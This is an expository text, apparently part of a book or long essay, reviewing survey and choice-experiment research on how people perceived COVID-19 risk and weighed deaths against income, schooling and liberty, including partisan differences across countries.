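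Fox-Glassman and Weber found that the order of the 30 items had hardly changed in 35 years. Dread had more influence on perceived risk than in 1978, and it depended more on whether people took the risk voluntarily and could control it. The study had only 75 usable participants, so the size of these changes is uncertain.

### Where COVID-19 falls on these scales

Researchers generally place a new pandemic high on both dimensions. *Motivating Protective Behavior against COVID-19* describes pandemics as hard to observe and control, catastrophic, and poorly understood by scientists. This profile, which nuclear power shares, would lead one to expect more fear of COVID-19 than its death count alone would produce.

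Surveys have not reproduced the two dimensions as clearly for COVID-19. *Credible Threat* analysed people's ratings of the coronavirus and climate change and found a main dimension that combined dread with moral judgement, while the remaining ratings formed no clear pattern. *Typology and Characteristics of COVID-19 Preventive Measures Implementation* surveyed 1,200 people and found one dimension covering lethality, catastrophe, threat to future generations and difficulty of reducing the risk, and a minor one covering familiarity and the number of people exposed.

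The difference in method probably explains much of this. Fischhoff and colleagues averaged everyone's ratings of each hazard and looked for patterns across 30 hazards, which differed from one another in many ways at once. Studies of a single disease look for patterns across people. Nuclear power may be both more dreaded and less familiar than skiing even if the people who dread COVID-19 most are not the ones who find it least familiar. The older research is therefore better evidence for why people feared COVID-19 more than influenza than for why some people feared COVID-19 more than others did.

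People can also stop dreading a hazard. Jeong, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Political construction of risk perception and preventive behaviour during the COVID-19 pandemic*, report that South Koreans came to see COVID-19 as familiar after the Omicron variant began to spread there in December 2021, even though tens of thousands were testing positive every day. Earlier Korean research found that perceived risk followed the logarithm of the case count, so a rise from 100 to 1,000 daily cases raised perceived risk as much as a rise from 10,000 to 100,000.

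Jeong and colleagues call this psychic numbing, which implies that people had stopped responding properly. But some of the change was sensible, because most Koreans had been vaccinated by then and infection was much less likely to kill them. People who had grown used to the virus and people who had correctly lowered their estimate of its fatality rate would have given the same answers.

### Risks too small to worry about

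Some people treat any risk below a certain level as zero. Psychologists call this a threshold model, and they have often seen it in people who decline to protect themselves against floods. Botzen, Duijndam and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral biases and heuristics in perceptions of COVID‐19 risks and prevention decisions*, looked for this pattern in a survey of 3,600 Dutch homeowners in June and July 2020. The first wave of COVID-19 had passed by then, and recorded daily infections had fallen from a peak of 1,394 in April to 83 on the day the survey began.

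Botzen and colleagues conclude from a survey that people who thought infection too unlikely to worry about simplified the risk, also expecting milder consequences and wanting less protection. They found that precautions were more closely related to people's perceptions and feelings about the risk than to local infections, hospital admissions and deaths. The survey cannot show which belief came first, because someone who already thinks the disease is mild has less reason to care about catching it. The 2,705 people in the main analysis were older, richer and better educated than the Dutch population.

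People who agree on a probability can still act differently if they ignore risks below different thresholds. Suppose two people both put their chance of infection at 0.5% a week. One ignores anything below 1% and the other anything below 0.1%, so only the second takes precautions. If the exposure continues, the first is making a mistake, because his chance of infection over six months is about 12%, far above his threshold.

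A threshold makes even less sense for a government, which has to consider the total number of infections. In a country of 17 million, a 0.5% chance of infection per person each week means about 85,000 infections a week.

### Worldview as a source of fear

People's fears often match their politics, which dread and thresholds do not explain. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that nobody can worry about every danger, so people choose the worries that support the way of life they prefer. Someone who values free enterprise will tend to dismiss pollution because taking it seriously would justify regulating business, and someone who distrusts large corporations will tend to emphasise it for the same reason.

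The Yale law professor Dan Kahan developed this into a theory he calls cultural cognition, which researchers can test with surveys. He places people on two scales. One runs from hierarchy to equality, and the other from individualism, the view that people should look after themselves without interference, to communitarianism, the view that society should secure everyone's welfare. The proposed mechanism is a kind of motivated reasoning, which means interpreting information to support a conclusion one already favours. A person's friends and colleagues usually share his values and may lose respect for him if he disagrees with them about a contested danger. Because his own opinion has almost no effect on the danger, he has more to gain from fitting in than from being right.

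Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman tested part of this mechanism in *Cultural cognition of scientific consensus* (2011), an experiment with about 1,500 American adults. Participants saw the credentials of an invented author, including a doctorate and a post at a leading university, and read an excerpt in which he described a risk as either high or low. The risks were climate change, nuclear waste and laws that let people carry concealed handguns. Participants then judged whether he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. They were much more likely to call the same man an expert when his conclusion suited their values.

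This could explain why people on both sides of an argument sincerely believe they are following the science. Each side counts the scientists it regards as genuine and finds that most agree with it. In a pandemic, an individualist who expects a severe disease to lead to a lockdown has a motive to trust researchers who call the disease mild, although the need for a lockdown has no bearing on how severe the disease is.

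Critics have pointed out that the experiment's results can be explained without any wish to fit in. Someone who already has good reason to think a danger is serious should think less of a professor who denies it. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that a threat is serious and gives an unknown author a 70% chance of being a real expert. Real experts are right 80% of the time, and impostors 50%. The reader should raise the chance that the author is an expert to 78% if he says the threat is serious, and lower it to 55% if he says it is not. A reader who began 90% sure of the opposite should do the reverse. Both would be reasoning correctly from their prior beliefs, so the experiment cannot separate group loyalty from ordinary differences in those beliefs.

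The psychologist Sander van der Linden has a different objection, that the theory is partly circular. Kahan's scales measure opinions about the proper role of government, which are already political, so it is not surprising that they predict other political opinions. The problem is worse in a pandemic, because one statement on the individualism scale is that the government interferes too much in everyday life. In 2020 a person could agree with that simply because he was angry about the lockdown.

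*COVID-19 risk perception* (Schneider, Dryhurst, van der Linden and colleagues, 2021), the most detailed British study, used the scale in a survey of 6,281 UK residents, conducted in five rounds between March 2020 and January 2021. The researchers combined answers to six questions into a perceived-risk score from 1 to 7. The average score was 5.45 in March 2020, fell to 4.90 in July and rose to 5.35 in January.

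Individualism was the best predictor of perceived risk in every round. Over all rounds it accounted for 11% of the variation between people, with individualists perceiving less risk. Believing that one's own actions make a difference accounted for 5% and willingness to make sacrifices for others for 2.5%, and both went with higher perceived risk. Political ideology made no clear difference in March, but from July onwards people on the right perceived less risk. The number of new cases confirmed nationally the day before each person answered accounted for only about 1% of the variation (a correlation of 0.10).

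Schneider and colleagues conclude that psychological factors predict perceived risk better than the objective severity of the situation. That comparison is unfair because everyone who answered on the same day had the same national case numbers. Those numbers could explain changes over time but not disagreements between people on the same day, and differences between the five survey rounds made up just 3.5% of the variation. The study supports a weaker claim, that people in the same country at the same moment had very different views of the danger and that their values predicted part of the difference, though even individualism left almost nine tenths of the variation unexplained.

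### Party loyalty in the United States

American research suggests that party can override the effect of ideology. Before the pandemic, many studies had found that social conservatives, people who favour traditional norms, try harder than liberals to avoid infection, so one would have expected them to be especially careful about COVID-19. In *Of pathogens and party lines* (2021), Samore, Fessler and colleagues reported two studies from the spring and summer of 2020. Among Democrats, the more socially conservative took more precautions, but there was no such link among Republicans and independents. Their distrust of scientists and of liberal and moderate news sources, and their conservative economic views, seemed to explain the difference.

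Republicans were also hearing from leaders who played down the danger. President Trump compared COVID-19 to influenza, argued against mask mandates and later admitted that he had deliberately minimised the risk. Kiviniemi, Orom and colleagues (2022) surveyed 410 American adults in June 2020 for *Prevention is political*. On a four-point scale of fear of catching the virus, strong Democrats scored 2.52 and strong Republicans 1.47. The two groups were much closer on how likely they thought they were to catch it, at 1.94 and 1.76 on another four-point scale.

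Other answers in the survey suggest that the parties differed in their estimates of the probability as well as in dread. Strong Democrats were taking more precautions, which should have lowered their own chance of infection. When asked about the average American, who may or may not have been careful, they rated the chance of infection at 3.11 and strong Republicans rated it at 2.19. Strong Democrats also expected the illness to be more serious than strong Republicans did. Part of the difference in fear therefore came from different beliefs about the facts, as it did in the larger surveys.

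### Ideology or loyalty to the government

These findings fit two explanations. People on the right may worry less about a disease because they dislike the measures it would justify. Or supporters of whoever is in power may worry less because they trust the government to cope, or because admitting to a crisis would embarrass it. Both explanations predict that Republicans would worry less in the United States in 2020, so researchers need countries where the predictions differ to tell the explanations apart.

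South Korea had a progressive president until 10 May 2022 and a conservative one afterwards. Jeong and colleagues used 80 surveys of 1,000 people each, which a polling company ran every two weeks between February 2020 and April 2023. People who shared the government's political outlook trusted its handling of the epidemic more, perceived less risk and took fewer precautions. Early in the pandemic, conservatives were therefore more worried than progressives, the opposite of the American pattern. The conservative party was then attacking the government for refusing to ban travellers from China.

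Canada differed from both countries. Merkley, Bridgman and colleagues (2020), in *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus*, looked at what members of the federal Parliament said about COVID-19 in the first months of the pandemic. They found no member of any party playing it down, and support for social distancing was high among supporters of all parties.

| Place and time | Party in power | Who perceived less risk | Does ideology fit? | Does loyalty to the government fit? |
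|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2020 | Republican | Republicans | Yes | Yes |
| United States, 2024 | Democratic | Republicans | Yes | No |
| United Kingdom, from July 2020 | Conservative | The right | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea, to May 2022 | Progressive | Progressives | No | Yes |
| South Korea, after May 2022 | Conservative | Conservatives | Yes | Yes |
| Canada, early 2020 | Liberal | Little difference | No | No |

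Neither explanation fits every row. A better explanation is that people follow what their own side's leaders say about the threat. Republican leaders kept minimising it after losing the presidency, Korean conservatives attacked a progressive government for letting the virus in, and Canadian leaders gave their supporters no reason to disagree. This also allows for the British results, in which ideology began to matter only after the first few months.

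The evidence from six comparisons is limited. Politicians also follow their voters, so Trump may have been saying what many Republicans already wanted to hear. Jeong and colleagues surveyed different people each time, so they could not see whether individuals changed their minds when the government changed. They assumed in their statistical model that trust affects perceived risk, but fear may also reduce people's trust in the government.

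People who trust the government to contain an epidemic have good reason to expect a smaller one. Schneider and colleagues found that Britons who trusted the government perceived less risk, while those who trusted scientists and doctors perceived more. Both groups could have been drawing sensible conclusions from what they heard, since ministers tend to say that things are under control and scientists tend to warn that they might not be. The two groups disagree about whom to believe, but they may have the same values.

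### American opinion after five years

*Americans’ views on COVID-19 risk and the country’s response to health emergencies* (2025) reports on an October 2024 survey of 9,593 American adults by Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. In that survey, 21% called the coronavirus a major threat to the health of the population, down from 67% in July 2020. The share fell from 85% to 29% among Democrats and from 46% to 13% among Republicans.

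The gap between Democrats and Republicans who saw COVID-19 as a major threat shrank from 39 points in 2020 to 16 in 2024, partly because few people in either party were still worried. The relative gap grew, with Democrats 1.8 times as likely as Republicans to see a major threat in 2020 and 2.2 times as likely in 2024. The parties also still disagreed about whether COVID-19 was worse than a cold or flu. In 2024, 76% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans said it was, though by then the disease was milder and most people were immune.

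Personal experience cannot explain the difference between the parties. Tyson, Lipka and Deane (2025), in *5 Years Later*, found that almost identical shares of Republicans and Democrats thought they had caught the virus. Overall, 75% of Black adults and 51% of white adults said that COVID-19 was worse than a cold or flu, but among Democrats the two groups were only three points apart.

Judgements of the pandemic response also divided by party. Sixty-two per cent of Republicans thought there should have been fewer restrictions in their area, compared with 15% of Democrats, and 55% of Republicans thought local schools had stayed closed too long, compared with 17% of Democrats. Eight in ten Republicans said the news media had exaggerated the risks, as did three in ten Democrats. Fifty-nine per cent of Republicans said Trump had got the risks about right, while 81% of Democrats said he had not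 taken them seriously enough.

Republicans became less trusting over time. The share who approved of how public health officials were responding fell from 84% in March 2020 to 26% in January 2022, and the share who trusted scientists to act in the public interest fell from 85% in April 2020 to 61% in October 2023. At first, most people in both parties also supported closing businesses and banning gatherings. Republicans who now say there should have been fewer restrictions may have since learned about the drawbacks, or may have forgotten what they thought at the time.

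### Misremembered fear

People misremember how frightened they were, in a direction that suits their present views. *Learning from the past?* (Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues, 2023) summarises a study in which Germans answered questions about the pandemic in 2020 and again at the end of 2022, when they also had to recall their earlier answers. Vaccinated people tended to remember seeing more risk, and trusting scientists more, than they had reported in 2020. Unvaccinated people tended to remember seeing less risk than they had reported. The errors were largest among people whose vaccination status was an important part of their identity.

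In a follow-up study, a substantial payment for accurate recall reduced the errors. People who had forgotten could not have done much better for money, so some must have been able to remember more accurately than they did without it. Allcott and colleagues also paid people for accurate forecasts, and this did not narrow the gap between American parties. But their payments were much smaller, and people making forecasts had no correct answer to remember.

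These memory errors matter to arguments about the past, because people with more distorted memories also judged political decisions more extremely, whether for or against. Suppose two Germans both rated their risk at 4 out of 7 in 2020, but by late 2022 one remembers a 5 and the other a 3. The first would think the lockdown answered a danger that everybody felt, and the second would think it was an overreaction and that he had known so from the start. They would now disagree about how serious the risk had seemed in 2020, although they gave it the same rating at the time.

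Sprengholz and colleagues also report a survey in ten countries, where people with polarised perceptions of the past were less willing to follow rules in a future pandemic and more inclined to punish politicians and scientists. This is a correlation, and anger at politicians could distort memory as easily as distorted memory could cause anger.

### Whether dread is a mistake

Even with accurate memories and no party loyalty, people would still dread some hazards more than others that kill as many people. *Risk Within Reason* (Zeckhauser and Viscusi, 1990) treats much of this as error, arguing that society gives too much weight to unlikely but striking dangers, such as terrorism and traces of cancer-causing chemicals, and too little to cars and diet.

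Spending too much on dreaded hazards means that fewer lives are saved. Suppose a government has 100 million euros to spend on safety, and that preventing a death costs 10 million euros for a dreaded hazard and 2 million for road accidents. Spending everything on the dreaded hazard would save 10 people, while spending it on road safety would save 50. The families of the other 40 might fairly ask why those deaths mattered less because they happened on the road.

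The reply is that death counts leave out things people have good reason to care about. This argument works for some parts of dread but not others.

Lack of consent is a good reason to treat a hazard differently. A skier gets pleasure along with the danger and can stop, whereas a care-home resident who catches a virus from a visitor never agreed to the risk and gains nothing from it. Most people think it is worse to impose a danger on someone than to let them choose it, and counting deaths does not capture that difference.

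The fear of many deaths at once can also be reasonable. A disaster that kills ten thousand people in a month can overwhelm hospitals, so that patients with other illnesses die too, whereas the same number of deaths spread over ten years will not. But a complete forecast would already include those further deaths, so adding a penalty for catastrophe would count them twice.

A risk's unfamiliarity justifies extra caution only until the risk is understood. In February 2020 nobody knew the fatality rate of COVID-19 precisely, and it could have been much higher than it turned out to be. Once researchers had measured the rate by age in hundreds of surveys, the disease's newness was no longer a reason to fear it more than an old disease with the same rate.

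Fear itself is the hardest part to assess. It is unpleasant and makes people avoid things they enjoy, so reducing it has some value. But fear is not evidence that the danger is greater, and a government may be able to relieve it more cheaply by giving people accurate information than by preventing the hazard.

A person can account for the reasonable part of dread in the decision rule by placing a higher value on preventing certain deaths. Marta, who valued each death prevented at 3 million euros, opposed the measure once she learned that it would cost 40 billion and save only 10,000 lives. If she decides that deaths from an imposed risk should count double, the benefit rises from 30 billion to 60 billion and she supports it again. To be consistent, she must also be willing to pay up to 6 million for each death prevented from other imposed risks, such as air pollution. If she isn't, her higher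 value for COVID-19 deaths probably reflects fear of that disease.

Lockdowns also have several of the qualities that make a hazard dreadful, because they are imposed, unfamiliar and hard to escape. Someone who gives the virus extra weight because people did not choose it has to give some extra weight to the confinement as well.

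## Weighing lives against income, schooling and liberty

When two people disagree about a lockdown, it is usually hard to tell whether they have different values or expect different results. Economists can separate the two with choice experiments, which ask people to choose between policies with stated outcomes. From many such choices, researchers infer how much weight people give each outcome. Two people who choose differently after reading the same outcomes probably disagree about values.

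### How a choice experiment works

For *Diabolical dilemmas of COVID-19*, Chorus, Sandorf and Mouter (2020) surveyed 1,009 Dutch adults on 22 April 2020. Each person chose nine times between two ways of easing the lockdown, which were described by seven outcomes rather than by rules on shops, schools or masks. The outcomes were deaths caused by the crisis by the following January (8,000 to 18,500), children with a lasting educational disadvantage (10,000 to 250,000), a one-off tax on every household (1,000 to 5,500 euros), lasting physical injuries, lasting mental injuries, households with a long-term loss of income, and pressure on health workers.

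Chorus and colleagues analysed the choices with a logit model. It gives each package a score, V, by multiplying each outcome by a weight and adding up the results. The probability that a person chooses package A over package B is then

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

where e is about 2.718. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, the probability is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, 88%. It never reaches 100% because the model allows for influences that researchers cannot see, such as a misread number. Chorus and colleagues looked for the weights that made the 9,081 choices they had observed as likely as possible.

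The weights were −0.572 for every 10,000 deaths and −0.382 for every 100,000 lasting mental injuries, so one death counted as much as about 15 mental injuries. By the same calculation, the average person would accept 10 lasting physical injuries, 18 children with a lasting educational disadvantage, or 77 households with a lasting loss of income to avoid one death. Avoiding 10,000 deaths was worth a tax of 2,912 euros per household, or about 2.3 million euros per death. This is close to the 2.61 million euros that the Dutch road authority uses as the value of a statistical life.

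### Three groups behind the average

Few people in the sample had average preferences. Chorus and colleagues also used a latent class model, which looks for groups of people whose choices reflect similar weights, and settled on three. A "health-first" group (51% of the sample) gave deaths and pressure on health workers about the average weight and everything else much less. An "all-effects" group (29%), better educated than the rest, gave substantial weight to every outcome. A "tax-focused" group (20%) cared a great deal about the tax and gave deaths a weight too small to distinguish from zero. Judging by the published weights, the groups would accept very different sacrifices to prevent deaths.

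| What people would accept | Tax-focused | All-effects | Health-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children with a lasting educational disadvantage, to avoid one death | 6 | 12 | 61 |
| Households with a lasting loss of income, to avoid one death | 29 | 54 | 149 |
| Tax per household, to avoid 10,000 deaths | €300 | €4,400 | €9,600 |

Even the average depends on the model. When Chorus and colleagues allowed for the three groups in their model, the average sacrifice people would accept to prevent one death rose from 18 children to about 37, and from 77 households to about 100.

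Suppose package A would lead to 10,000 more deaths than package B but cost each household 3,000 euros less in tax, and the two are otherwise identical. In the simple model, the deaths lower A's score by 0.572 and the tax saving raises it by 0.588 (3 × 0.196). The scores are almost equal, so the model predicts that the country will split about evenly, but using separate weights for each group gives a different prediction.

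| Group | Effect of the extra deaths | Effect of the lower tax | Difference in score | Support for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax-focused | −0.291 | +2.943 | +2.652 | 93% |
| All-effects | −1.026 | +0.702 | −0.324 | 42% |
| Health-first | −0.568 | +0.177 | −0.391 | 40% |

On these figures, a fifth of the country is nearly unanimous for A and the rest lean towards B, although everyone has read the same outcomes. An opinion poll that found an even split might hide this division and suggest that most people could hardly decide.

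People's fear for their own safety does not seem to explain which group they belonged to. Chorus and colleagues asked people how likely they or their relatives were to catch the virus, become seriously ill, go to hospital or die. None of the answers predicted which group a person was in when the researchers used a simpler model with two groups. People with an infected relative were less likely to be in the group that gave deaths little weight (about 8% were, compared with 19% of other people). But only 58 people had an infected relative, and the difference could be due to chance.

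The experiment left participants to make their own assumptions about some facts, including the ages of those who died. Chorus and colleagues had listed deaths by age in a draft, but dropped this after officials said that age was not relevant to their decisions. The tax-focused group gave lasting physical injuries about twice the average weight, so its members were not indifferent to health. Some of them may have assumed that most of those who died would be very old and close to death anyway, and the experiment cannot distinguish this factual belief from placing a low value on life.

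### The same question in other countries

Researchers ran similar experiments in other European countries, and the results depended heavily on what the packages included. Krauth, Oedingen and colleagues (2021), in *Public Preferences for Exit Strategies From COVID-19 Lockdown in Germany*, surveyed 1,020 people a week after the Dutch study. Their packages listed dates for reopening schools and restaurants, hospital capacity and unemployment, but not deaths. About 46% wanted an early reopening and did not mind if intensive care units were temporarily overloaded. Of this group, 23% saw little risk from the virus, compared with 11% of everyone else, and the group also trusted institutions less.

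The difference in design may explain why this seems to contradict the Dutch finding. A German who thought the virus was mild could expect few deaths from an early reopening, whereas every Dutch respondent saw how many people would die under each package. The contrast suggests that people's sense of danger affects their opinions mainly by changing the results they expect from a policy.

Belle and Cantarelli (2021), in *Your Money, Your Life, or Your Freedom?*, asked 1,500 Italians to choose between situations that differed in the share of deaths avoided in their region (25%, 50% or 75%) and the share of monthly income they would lose (25%, 50% or 75%). Raising the income loss from 50% to 75% put people off almost twice as much as lowering the share of deaths avoided from 50% to 25%. Belle and Cantarelli conclude that Italians appear to value money over lives.

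Someone who would rather keep a quarter of everyone's income than prevent a quarter of the deaths does not necessarily value money above lives, because equal percentages are not equal amounts. Suppose a region has a million earners on 1,600 euros a month and expects 1,000 deaths. A quarter of the deaths is 250 lives, and a quarter of everyone's income for one month is 400 million euros. A person who chooses the income is refusing to pay 1.6 million euros for each life, but might gladly pay a million.

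Mühlbacher, Sadler and Jordan (2022) surveyed 3,006 Germans for *Population preferences for non-pharmaceutical interventions to control the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* and found that loss of income affected choices most, followed by deaths and the risk of infection. But the worst income loss in the survey was 75% or 100% of a year's income, while the worst death toll was 20% or 30% above normal. An outcome looks more important when a survey includes a wider range of it, so deaths might have ranked first if the maximum income loss had been smaller.

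Filippin and Mantovani (2025), in *Moral preferences over health-wealth trade-offs*, avoided this problem by asking people to trade only deaths against job losses, at stated rates. In December 2021 they recruited 2,490 people in Italy, Britain and the United States, who each chose 25 times between a scenario with fewer deaths and one with fewer job losses. When one job was lost for every four lives saved, 92% of choices favoured fewer deaths. When 100 jobs were lost for each life saved, 40% did.

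Having caught the virus, or lost someone close to them to it, made no clear difference to people's average choice, but political outlook did. Left-wing Americans chose fewer deaths 15 percentage points more often than right-wing Americans, a gap about twice as wide as in Britain or Italy. Everyone had read the same outcomes, so this part of the political disagreement is probably about values. The samples did not represent the three populations, so the gap among all voters could be larger or smaller.

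People's preferences also did not match their governments' policies. Americans chose fewer deaths most often (73%) and Italians least often (60%), although Italy had imposed the strictest measures. Filippin and Mantovani had expected the opposite.

### How much liberty is worth

The Dutch packages left out liberty, so respondents who hated the lockdown itself could not show it. *Public acceptability of non-pharmaceutical interventions to control a pandemic in the UK* (Loría-Rebolledo, Ryan and colleagues, 2022) included it. Its survey of more than 4,000 adults in late 2020 described restrictions by colour, from green to red, along with their length, the deaths, the job losses and the effect on people's spending. The estimates imply that people in England would accept about 3.7 more deaths per 10,000 inhabitants to live under yellow restrictions instead of red ones for the same number of weeks.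 In Wales the figure was about 1.7.

Whether these preferences favour a lockdown depends on how many lives it saves. Loría-Rebolledo and colleagues calculate that people in England would accept one week of strict lockdown if it saved at least 14,170 lives. Modellers had estimated that locking down a week earlier in the first wave would have saved 20,000 lives, close to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's later figure. By either estimate, most people's preferences favoured the earlier lockdown. If it had saved only 10,000 lives, the same preferences would have counted against it.

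Filipe, Valente de Almeida and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-offs during the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed 2,191 people in Portugal during its deadliest wave. On average, respondents would accept six months of full lockdown instead of mild restrictions if it avoided about 24 deaths a day, or about 4,300 in total. The average threshold was 8 deaths a day for women and 53 for men. The survey reached people through social media and university mailing lists, and 63% were under 35, so the averages may not hold for the country.

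Some people reject the idea that a loss of liberty can be measured in deaths. They think the state may confine a person only to prevent harm to others, and that this justifies isolating someone who is infected but not someone who is probably healthy. A lockdown confines both. If an infected person who goes out passes the virus to one other person, and 0.5% of infected people die, going out has a 1 in 200 chance of causing a death. For someone with a 1% chance of being infected, the chance is 1 in 20,000.

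Supporters of lockdown can accept this arithmetic but consider the total deaths across the population. If 10 million people each take that 1 in 20,000 risk, about 500 people die, not counting anyone infected later in the chain. Where tests are scarce, the government also cannot tell who is infected. The two sides agree on the numbers but disagree about whether to judge each person's conduct separately or the combined result of everyone's conduct.

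Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues (2023), in *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis*, collected about 550,000 survey responses from 15 countries. Early in the pandemic, an average of 77% of people said they would sacrifice civil liberties during a crisis like it, with shares ranging from 42% in Japan to 83% in China. In every country, people with less income or education were less willing to do so. Black Americans were also less willing, although COVID-19 hit their communities hard. Alsan and colleagues relate this to a long struggle for equal rights and to having few other ways of gaining political power.

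They describe a person as giving up a particular liberty once the danger seems greater than some threshold, which differs between people and between liberties. Two people may therefore disagree because they perceive different levels of danger or because they have different thresholds, and the surveys do not separate these two causes. Information about overwhelmed hospitals and the spread of the virus made people more worried, and a one-standard-deviation increase in worry raised willingness to give up rights by 16 percentage points.

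The same information changed people's answers to a question that looks like a pure value judgement. Alsan and colleagues asked how many of every 100 people who would otherwise die a policy must save before respondents would support it. For tracking the phones of infected people, the average answer was 49 without the information, and the added worry lowered it by about 11. People could answer differently without changing their values, because saving 40 of every 100 means 400 lives in an epidemic that would kill 1,000 and 40,000 in one that would kill 100,000.

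In an earlier version of the paper, Alsan and colleagues report giving another group information about the drastic measures in China and South Korea and about fears that such powers would outlast the crisis. People who read it became less willing to give up their rights. Two people who value a freedom equally can reasonably disagree about giving it up if one expects to get it back after the crisis and the other expects to lose it for good.

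### The interests of the young

Critics of school closures could point out that children lost schooling mainly to protect older people, and that they could neither vote on the closures nor refuse them. Defenders could answer that children live with adults and can infect them, and that a child who loses a parent is also worse off.

Older people in the Dutch experiment were not the most willing to sacrifice schooling for lives, though they would have been if each generation had followed its own interests. The estimates imply that men aged 18 to 25 with little education would accept a lasting disadvantage for 52 children to avoid one death, while highly educated women aged 66 to 74 would accept it for only 24. In an American survey from the same month, people aged 65 and over wanted a lockdown about six days shorter than people under 35 did. Filippin and Mantovani found that older people chose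 fewer deaths slightly more often, but the average age in their national samples was between 29 and 40, so their results are a weaker guide to pensioners' views.

In the survey by Krauth and colleagues, people aged 65 and over cared most about avoiding a quarantine for the over-70s, while those under 50 hardly minded one. Parents of schoolchildren had little preference between reopening schools early or late, but people without schoolchildren clearly preferred later reopening.

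Compensating children for lost schooling can change which policy people should prefer. The average Dutch person considered one death as bad as about 2.3 million euros of tax or lasting disadvantage for 18 children, which makes each child's disadvantage equivalent to about 130,000 euros of tax. If extra teaching could repair the damage for 20,000 euros a child, repairing it for all 18 would cost 360,000 euros. That is far less than these people would pay to avoid a death, so they should prefer to close the schools and pay for the teaching. Whether extra teaching would work is a question of fact, but the experiment excluded that possibility by defining the disadvantage as lasting.

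### Changing what people expect lockdowns to cost

Outside experiments, people have to guess how much harm a policy will do. The economists Sonja Settele and Cortnie Shupe tested how much these guesses matter in *Lives or Livelihoods?*, a survey of 8,861 Americans in April 2020. Participants read about two cities in the 1918 influenza pandemic, one of which stayed shut 60 days longer than the other. The city that reopened sooner ended up with 7% unemployment. Half the participants then learned that, according to recent research, the rate in the city that stayed shut longer was 6%, so the longer shutdown had not harmed employment.

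Everyone then saw a table of projected deaths for lockdowns of zero to six months and chose a length. Settele and Shupe based the table on a fatality rate of 2.4% for some participants and 0.4% for others, which meant 3,253,000 or 542,000 projected deaths with no lockdown. The average choice was about four months. People who expected lower economic costs because of the 1918 research wanted longer lockdowns, by 13 days for each standard deviation drop in expected cost. People also wanted longer lockdowns when the projected deaths were higher than they had expected.

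Democrats wanted a lockdown 24 days longer than otherwise similar Republicans did. They also expected it to cost the economy less, and the gap shrank by a quarter when Settele and Shupe adjusted for that expectation. Such an adjustment can mislead, because people who favor lockdowns may convince themselves that the economic cost is low. But among people who had not seen the research, the same difference in expected cost also went with 13 extra days, so the expectation probably does affect the preference. The remaining three quarters of the gap may come partly from other factual beliefs, such as how likely the virus was to return, and partly from values.

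The information affected people across the political spectrum. It had less effect on those with a medical condition that made COVID-19 more dangerous, who wanted strict measures regardless of the consequences.

### People who refuse to trade

Using a logit model means assuming that enough of one good can make up for the loss of another. Some people reject this assumption when lives are at stake. Early in the pandemic, Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York insisted that a human life could not be weighed against the economy, while President Trump said that the cure must not be worse than the disease.

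The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls a value sacred when a moral community treats it as having "infinite or transcendental significance" and so refuses to compare it with anything else. In 1997 he and the anthropologist Alan Fiske described taboo trade-offs, which exchange something sacred, such as a life, for something ordinary, such as money. People find it offensive, not just difficult, to be asked about such trade-offs. Choosing between two lives is a tragic trade-off, which people find painful but not shameful.

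In a later experiment, Tetlock and colleagues described a hospital director who had to decide whether to spend a million dollars to save one child or on the hospital's other needs. People judged the director more harshly if he saved the child after long thought than if he did so at once. When he had to choose which of two children to save, they admired him for taking his time. A minister who says that missed cancer treatment will also cause deaths may therefore be better received than one who talks about national income, even if both are describing harms of the same lockdown.

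Chorus and colleagues tried to measure this aversion by adding a penalty to the score of any package that had both more deaths and lower taxes than the alternative. In one version of the model, 54% of people applied a penalty of 0.42, which is enough to turn an even choice into a 40–60 split. Another 21% applied a penalty of 1.44, which turns it into 19–81. The remaining 25% seemed to favour packages that combined more deaths with lower taxes. But the penalty was hard to separate from the ordinary weights on deaths and taxes. When they held those weights fixed, only about 10% of people showed any aversion. The estimated share of people with the aversion therefore ranges from a tenth to three quarters, which is too wide to be of much use.

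A penalty of this kind is also weaker than a refusal, because a large enough tax cut would outweigh it. People who always choose the option with the fewest deaths come closer to treating life as sacred. In the survey by Loría-Rebolledo and colleagues, where each person made eight choices, about one in five did so in each of the four UK nations. In Filippin and Mantovani's experiment, where each person made 25, the shares were 34% in Britain, 31% in the United States and 15% in Italy.

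These shares probably overstate how many people would refuse every trade. Someone who always saved the life when 100 jobs were at stake might have hesitated at 10,000. Others may have looked only at the deaths to get through a tiring survey quickly. Mühlbacher and colleagues may instead have removed some people who sincerely held life to be sacred, since they excluded 461 people for reasons that included never making a trade-off, rushing their answers and failing control questions.

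More facts about lost income, schooling or liberty will not change the mind of someone who truly refuses to trade lives for them, since no loss would be large enough. But that person still needs facts about deaths. If a lockdown prevented 1,000 deaths from the virus and caused 1,200 from untreated illness, someone who wanted only to minimise deaths would have to oppose it.

### When fighting the virus becomes a moral cause

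A practical question can also become a moral one, a process psychologists call moralisation. In *Moralization of Covid-19 health response* (2021), Graso, Chen and Reynolds asked Americans to judge harms such as public shaming, deaths and illnesses, and abuse of power by the police. People found the same harms more acceptable when they resulted from efforts to limit COVID-19 rather than from efforts to protect the economy or reduce traffic deaths. The difference was larger among liberals and among people more worried about catching the virus.

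In a second experiment, New Zealanders rated one of two research proposals that gave the same amount of information about their methods. One questioned continuing the country's effort to eliminate the virus, and the other questioned ending it. People gave the first proposal lower ratings for quality.

If this reading is right, moralisation can lead people to excuse harms done in a good cause that they would condemn elsewhere, and so to misjudge the balance of harms and benefits. It can also lead them to discourage research that might show the cause to be mistaken. A school closure that does little good could then last longer because questioning it seems callous.

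The first experiment does not prove a distortion, though. A hundred deaths caused by a policy that saves 10,000 people are easier to justify than a hundred caused by a policy that saves 50. If participants believed fighting the virus saved more lives than the alternatives, they had good reason to judge its side effects less harshly. The second experiment is more troubling, because the quality of a study's methods does not depend on whether people welcome its question.

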